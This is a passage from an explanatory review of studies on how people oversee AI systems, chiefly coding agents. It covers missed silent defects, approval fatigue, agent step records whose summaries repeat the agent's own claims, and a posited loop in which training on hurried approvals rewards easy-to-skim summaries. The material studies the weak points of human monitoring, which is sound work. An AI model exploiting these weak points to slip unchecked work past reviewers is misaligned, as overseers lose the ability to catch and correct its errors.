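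The law students' higher catch rate needs another explanation, possibly that they knew more about the task. A reviewer can correct an error only if she can work out or recognise the right answer, and unassisted students were right on 88 percent of requirements. Shi and colleagues' unassisted committees were right on 37 percent of the items that Sonnet got wrong, and Xu and colleagues' raters were right on 19 percent of the items that GPT-5-mini got wrong.

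Skill does not seem to be enough, though. *EduPanel* (2026) tested a system in which three AI agents rate teaching videos, and planted errors in the ratings it showed to experts. The experts caught 44 percent of these errors and wrongly objected to 10 percent of the correct ratings.

Another possible explanation is that the students could easily check the assistant's advice. If the assistant gave a date for the last payment, a student could open the page and read it. Sonnet's candidate answers came with arguments, and to check an argument about whether a message is deceptive, a rater has to think through the whole question again. This fits the maze experiments, in which explanations reduced over-reliance when people could easily check them. Xu and colleagues also found that suggestions helped most when they made checking easier, for example by pointing a rater to one possibility in a long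 text.

The court assistant showed its verdict alongside the evidence, a design that had led to over-reliance in Jain and colleagues' fact-checking study. Reviewers can therefore still check a verdict well after seeing it, if the evidence is close at hand. But Worledge and colleagues did not test a version without citations, so it is unclear from their results how much the citations contributed. To find out, researchers could randomly assign similar reviewers to see a verdict alone, a verdict with an argument, a verdict with cited evidence, or the evidence alone, and plant the same errors in each version.

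Shi and colleagues suggest trying two designs next, one that shows evidence without a verdict and one that asks raters for their own judgement before they see any advice. The second would also preserve the raters' independent answers, which a developer could compare with the AI's even if the raters later changed their minds. But it would take more of their time, and attorneys at the Los Angeles court have only four minutes per case. Worledge and colleagues plan a year-long study there, which could show whether attorneys still open the cited pages after hundreds of cases.

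## Programmers who oversee coding agents

A coding agent is a language model connected to software that lets it edit files, run programs, read the results and try again. Like the law students who reviewed default judgments, a programmer who uses one has to approve work she didn't do. But she has unusually good conditions for catching the AI system's mistakes, because she also sets the task, decides what the agent may do without asking, and can run the finished code to see whether it works. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) call software something of an exception among the fields where people use agents, because programs can check the output and errors surface quickly. In law, by contrast, a qualified person has to assess the result.

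### What the work involves

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025 about how they supervise agents. Twelve worked at the same technology company as the researchers.

Before the agent starts, developers list actions it must never take, such as deleting certain files, and write standing instructions about the project. They then agree on a plan with the agent and split the job into small pieces to test separately. Some write the hardest few lines themselves to show the agent what they want. While the agent runs, they can watch a log of its steps and stop it. Afterwards they read the changed code, run tests and ask for corrections.

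These developers rarely watched an agent work, perhaps because the small tasks they gave it left little to watch. They talked most about reviewing the result, which they found hard because they understood the code less well than if they had written it. Reviewing was also hard because each correction could alter other parts of the program, so they had to read all the code again.

Developers reviewed code more closely when more was at stake. One developer read and approved every line of their part of a larger system, because colleagues relied on them to know exactly how the code worked. Another was happy to let the agent "run wild" when building a demonstration. Checking less is sensible for a demonstration, provided nobody later turns it into a product.

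### Shortcuts in review

Few developers could read everything the agent produced, so they used shortcuts. Many reviewed the agent's plan and assumed the agent had followed it. Many treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct. They skimmed summaries, file lists and function names for anything odd. They also tended to trust the agent on unfamiliar subjects, so they sometimes checked least where they were least able to notice a mistake. One developer had released a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier, after reading every line and deciding that the code "looked legit".

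Another developer gave the same prompt to two agents and trusted their reports more when the reports agreed. As with the two Patriot batteries, this agreement is only weak evidence that the reports are correct if both agents tend to make the same mistakes.

Dhanorkar and colleagues see these shortcuts as necessary adaptations rather than laziness, since nobody can follow everything an agent does. That seems fair, but the interviews cannot show how many errors the shortcuts let through. Measuring that would require testing developers on code with known defects.

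### Defects that passed the tests

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) studied 36 people with at least basic Python skills, who each used a coding agent on six short programming tasks. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others it had an obvious error that made the supplied tests fail, and in the remaining two it had a silent defect that the tests did not detect.

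Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent. The code had to pass the supplied tests before they could move on, but they were told in the instructions that these tests covered only basic functions and that passing them did not guarantee the code met every requirement. Even so, they fixed only 28 of the 71 silent defects (39 percent).

| What the code had to do | Silent defect | Defects fixed | Average confidence (1–5) |
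|---|---|---|---|
| Merge overlapping class times | Also merged classes that ran back to back | 8% | 4.08 |
| List who attended each class | Dropped people who attended more than one class | 25% | 4.08 |
| Report each machine's current status | Used the first reading listed, not the latest | 33% | 4.00 |
| Put a waiting list in order | Used a person's first listed request, not the earliest | 45% | 4.27 |
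| Combine duplicate class tags | Treated "HIIT" and "hiit" as different when sorting | 50% | 3.83 |
| Add up members' bills | Ignored refunds | 75% | 4.50 |

Each row covers 11 or 12 people, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but chance is unlikely to explain the gap between 8 percent and 75 percent. Some defects take a more unusual example to expose than others. Anyone who tries a refund will see that the bill is wrong, but to find the timetable error, a participant had to think of two classes where one starts at the exact minute the other ends.

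Confidence hardly varied between tasks, so a manager would have learned very little by asking participants which code needed a second look. In 34 of the 43 cases where a silent defect remained, participants rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5.

### Why people who ran tests still missed defects

In 65 of the 71 cases where the supplied tests passed, participants did more than accept the code. Dissanayake and colleagues traced where each attempt stopped and accounted for all 43 failures.

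| What happened | Cases |
|---|---|
| No check beyond the supplied tests | 6 |
| Only general checks, such as rerunning the example or asking the agent to "check" the code | 23 |
| Tested a plausible risk, but not the one that mattered | 5 |
| Produced a result that exposed the defect, but did not recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect, but did not fix it | 4 |

The largest group ran checks that could not have found the defect. In the billing task, rerunning the supplied example showed nothing wrong, and testing a cancelled charge would not have helped because the code handled cancellations properly. A participant needed to enter a charge and an equal refund, then check whether the total was zero. A test is useful only if the correct code and the faulty code would give different results, so the participant has to imagine the fault before choosing the test.

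This is why activity is a poor measure of oversight. Dissanayake and colleagues distinguish perceived oversight (how carefully and successfully people think they checked), behavioural oversight (what they visibly did to check) and effective oversight (whether they found and fixed the defect). The three can differ for the same person. Participants spent 62 percent of the time not typing in the successful cases, compared with 43 percent in the unsuccessful ones. An employer who tracked keystrokes might therefore underrate the most effective reviewers.

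Successful participants also spent longer on the task, averaging 10.8 minutes compared with 5.8 for the others. Some of the extra time must have gone into repairing the code, so the difference doesn't show that spending longer would have helped the others. On average, participants spent longer on the timetable task, which had the lowest success rate, than on the billing task, which had the highest.

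Participants' ratings of their own thoroughness were more informative than their confidence. Sixteen people fixed one silent defect and missed another, and ten of them said they had checked more thoroughly in the task where they succeeded. But they gave this rating after finishing, so finding the bug may have made them feel more thorough.

Programming skill seemed to help participants fix silent defects. Beginners fixed 17 percent of them, intermediate programmers 39 percent and advanced programmers 57 percent, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

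### Learning from failures

Participants' success rate rose from 28 percent in the first three tasks to 51 percent in the last three. Between the two halves, they learned which of their solutions had failed, and one said this made them suspect a trap. Participants ran extra checks about equally often in both halves, but more of the later checks tested something relevant, and participants interpreted the results better.

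That fits the evidence that people need feedback to learn when to doubt an AI. But everyone was told after three tasks which ones contained hidden errors, so practice may explain some of the improvement. Programmers don't get that feedback in ordinary work, so the lower figure may be closer to what happens there.

Dissanayake and colleagues also suggest that an obvious failure makes people more careful, but only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a task with failing tests, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The researchers call this evidence suggestive, but it may be weaker than that. Participants fixed 39 percent of silent defects that came before the obvious failure, so if the effect had merely worn off, the rate should have returned to about 39 percent instead of falling to 9. The 11 cases also came from only six people,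 and if they had fixed two defects instead of one, the difference would no longer be significant on a standard test.

The tasks were short and their defects were chosen and planted in advance, so the 39 percent is not an estimate of the share of bugs developers catch at work. Some participants also said they would have checked more if the stakes had been higher. Professional developers know their own code base, but they also have more code to read and may have a colleague waiting for the result.

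### Records of an agent's steps

A developer can also look at how an agent reached its result. Agents keep a record of their steps, but even a simple task can produce a long one. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) describes a system of five agents that had to find which two birthplaces of US presidents are farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages totaling 7,230 words.

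Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, looked for a more useful record in three studies of 12 people each. Their agent browsed the web instead of writing code, but its users had the same problem. In one study, participants judged the agent's answers using a flowchart of its steps, a short text linked to screenshots, or a checklist of the answer's requirements and the agent's assumptions. When the answer was wrong, they judged it correctly 39 percent of the time with the flowchart, 52 percent with the text and 65 percent with the checklist.

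The ranking is tentative because participants answered different questions with each design, and their explanations are more informative. Those who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's approach had seemed reasonable. This is the same shortcut as judging code by its plan, and it can fail because the agent may carry out a step of a sensible plan badly.

The researchers then linked the checklist to the full record and compared this version with the plain record. The counts in the first two rows below are calculated from the percentages and averages they report.

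| | Plain record | Record with linked checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Right answers accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Average time when catching an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when missing an error (1–7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The checklist saved some time but did not raise the catch rate, and people who missed an error were more confident with it. With so few participants, the study could have missed a modest improvement. Confidence probably rose because the researchers marked requirements as met based on the agent's record, so a step that the agent wrongly reported as complete got a green tick. Summarizing an agent's own account makes it easier to read but does not independently verify it.

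### What approval rates can show

Many agents ask for permission before certain actions, such as running a command or deleting a file. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* warns of "approval fatigue", in which users stop paying close attention to what they approve. However, the fact that users approve a high share of requests does not prove over-reliance.

A developer's approval rate mostly reflects how good the agent's requests are. Suppose that 97 of an agent's 100 requests are harmless. A developer who examines every request and makes no mistakes will approve 97 percent. A developer who refuses three at random will also approve 97 percent, but on average she will stop only 0.09 of the three harmful ones. Someone who approves everything unread will approve 100 percent, only three points more than the perfect reviewer.

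A rising approval rate is just as ambiguous. A developer may approve more requests because she has learned from experience which tasks suit the agent and how to set better limits on it, so fewer requests deserve refusal, or because she has stopped reading them. In interviews that Dissanayake and colleagues held before their experiment, one user described checking an AI's work at first and then letting it work unchecked once it seemed to be doing well. By Moray's standard, that is complacency only if the remaining errors warranted more checking.

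*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* proposes more informative signs of trouble, such as review time that falls while approvals stay constant, or that does not rise when the agent's actions become more complex. These signs are still indirect, because developers also read faster as they gain experience. Employers could learn more by planting requests that a careful user should refuse and counting how many people approve them.

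### More code per developer

Agents also increase the amount of code that somebody has to review. Dhanorkar and colleagues cite a natural experiment in which organisations that used Cursor's coding agent merged 26 percent more changes into their shared code than those that did not.

Managers may wrongly conclude that quality has held up when a team merges far more changes and reverts the same share of them as before. The team may be reviewing each change less carefully, and the resulting defects may not have surfaced yet. The following illustrative numbers assume that 5 percent of proposed changes are defective and that the team eventually reverts one in five of the defective changes it merges.

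| | Before agents | With agents |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed changes | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Defects that reviewers catch | 60% | 30% |
| Defective changes merged | 20 | 70 |
| Changes reverted, as a share of those proposed | 0.4% | 0.7% |

The number of defects that get through more than triples, while the revert rate rises by only 0.3 percentage points, which a manager could easily mistake for noise. Silent defects like those in the programming experiment might stay in a program for months. Developers may also fix a defect with a new change instead of reverting the old one, so the defect does not show up in the revert rate.

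The share of proposed changes that reviewers accept is also hard to interpret. Less thorough review should raise it, but the agent proposing more bad changes can lower it and cancel out the increase.

To separate the two explanations, a company could take random samples of changes merged before and after it introduced agents. Experienced reviewers could then look for defects without knowing which period each change came from. The company would need to follow both sets for the same length of time, count later repairs as well as reverts, and compare changes of similar size and difficulty. Records of review time would help, but only alongside the defect counts, since better tests might allow quicker reviews without lowering quality.

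Volume may also rise when a developer runs several agents at once. None of the studies described here varied the number of agents per person. In the first study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, every participant ran three web tasks at the same time, and 16 of the 31 completed attempts ended with a wrong result. No group did one task at a time, so divided attention may not have caused the errors. Fan-out would give a rough limit on how many agents a developer can keep busy, but judging by the escaped-error calculation, she may stop checking their work properly well before she reaches that limit.

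### Do agents weaken the people who oversee them?

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* mainly argues that "oversight degrades the overseer". Agents produce more material than users can follow and frequently interrupt them with requests, most of which are routine. Users respond with quick, shallow judgements. They also get less practice in the skills needed to spot the agent's mistakes, as Bainbridge expected of industrial operators.

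The paper also describes a possible feedback loop. AI developers often use people's approval to train or evaluate agents. If tired users approve confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, training may produce more of them, which would make careful review even harder. This risk is plausible, but the paper presents no experiment in which it occurred.

The evidence for the rest of the argument is mixed. Studies of people who lose access to an AI somewhat support the claim about skills, within the limits already described. In the programming experiment, however, people who often delegated work to agents caught silent defects about as well as people who seldom did. This is only weak evidence against the argument, because the sample was small and frequent users may have started out more skilled.

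In response to the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines, the paper argues that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, whereas an agent takes actions while the person tries to keep up. It adds that agents are changing too fast for habits to settle. The improvement between the two halves of the programming experiment suggests that people can adapt quickly when they are told what they missed. Whether they adapt at work therefore depends partly on how soon they hear about their mistakes.

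Samir Passi co-wrote this paper, the interview study and *The Oversight Fallacy*, so the three are not independent sources. Passi and Singh argue that a person can intervene usefully only if she knows what the agent can do, can see what it is doing and can control how it works. Someone who can pause the agent but do none of these things may end up taking the blame for failures that others caused.

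Both works want employers to take on more of the burden:

- *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* recommends breaks, rotation between tasks and regular work without AI. It would also have employers drop output targets that discourage careful review, and avoid giving approval duties to people who benefit from approving.
- Passi and Singh recommend that employers decide in advance who may stop an agent or demand that it redo its work, and give those people time and training. Employers should also secure the right to inspect an agent's records after a failure.

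Neither work tests these remedies. The case for removing output targets is strong, because a developer whose pay depends on the number of changes she merges has a reason not to look for defects. Breaks and rotation seem less likely to solve the problem seen in the programming experiment, where most participants who failed had tried to check but had chosen checks that could not expose the defect. They needed help working out what to test, so Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that tools should show which requirements the existing tests don't cover.

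### Automated tests and risky actions

An alternative is to rely less on people's attention and more on automated tests. A test that catches the refund error once will catch it in every later version of the program. One developer in the interviews argued that if people took full responsibility for the tests, they could stop reading the agent's code altogether.

Tests cover only what somebody thought to specify. If the agent writes the tests, it may repeat its misunderstanding in them. For example, an agent that treats refunds like cancellations may write a test that passes only if refunds have no effect, and its faulty code will pass.

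Faulty code can also pass a sound test by luck. Passi and Singh observed a biology laboratory that asked an agent to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off. The agent should have calculated an average for each fly and then combined them, but it used one fly's data for the whole group. That fly happened to be close to the average, so the answer fell within the permitted margin. The researchers discovered the mistake only when they examined how the agent had worked. A second set of flies would probably have exposed it too, which is a reason to test code on several datasets.

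Developers can also save their attention for actions that could do serious harm. Suppose an agent makes 100 permission requests a day and its user spends three seconds on each. If 95 of the requests are harmless, such as reading project files, the user could allow them in advance and spend a minute on each of the other five, for the same total of five minutes. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* recommends something similar, along with automated checks. It disagrees less than its title suggests with people who favour better tools, since it argues that such tools are necessary but probably not enough.

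That doubt is justified, because limits on risky actions would not have prevented any of the silent defects in the programming experiment. An ordinary line of code can make a program ignore a refund without any dangerous command. Limits on actions protect against deleted data, and tests protect against mistakes that somebody foresaw, but a person still has to decide what the program should do in unusual cases.

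A developer can write tests before a coding agent starts, such as one that checks that a charge and an equal refund come to zero. She hasn't seen the agent's code yet, so its plausibility can't influence the test, and she doesn't have to notice the error herself later. Writing tests takes time and she will forget some cases, so someone still needs to read important code. But she can run the same tests on the work of every agent that attempts the task, whereas she has to divide her reading time between them.
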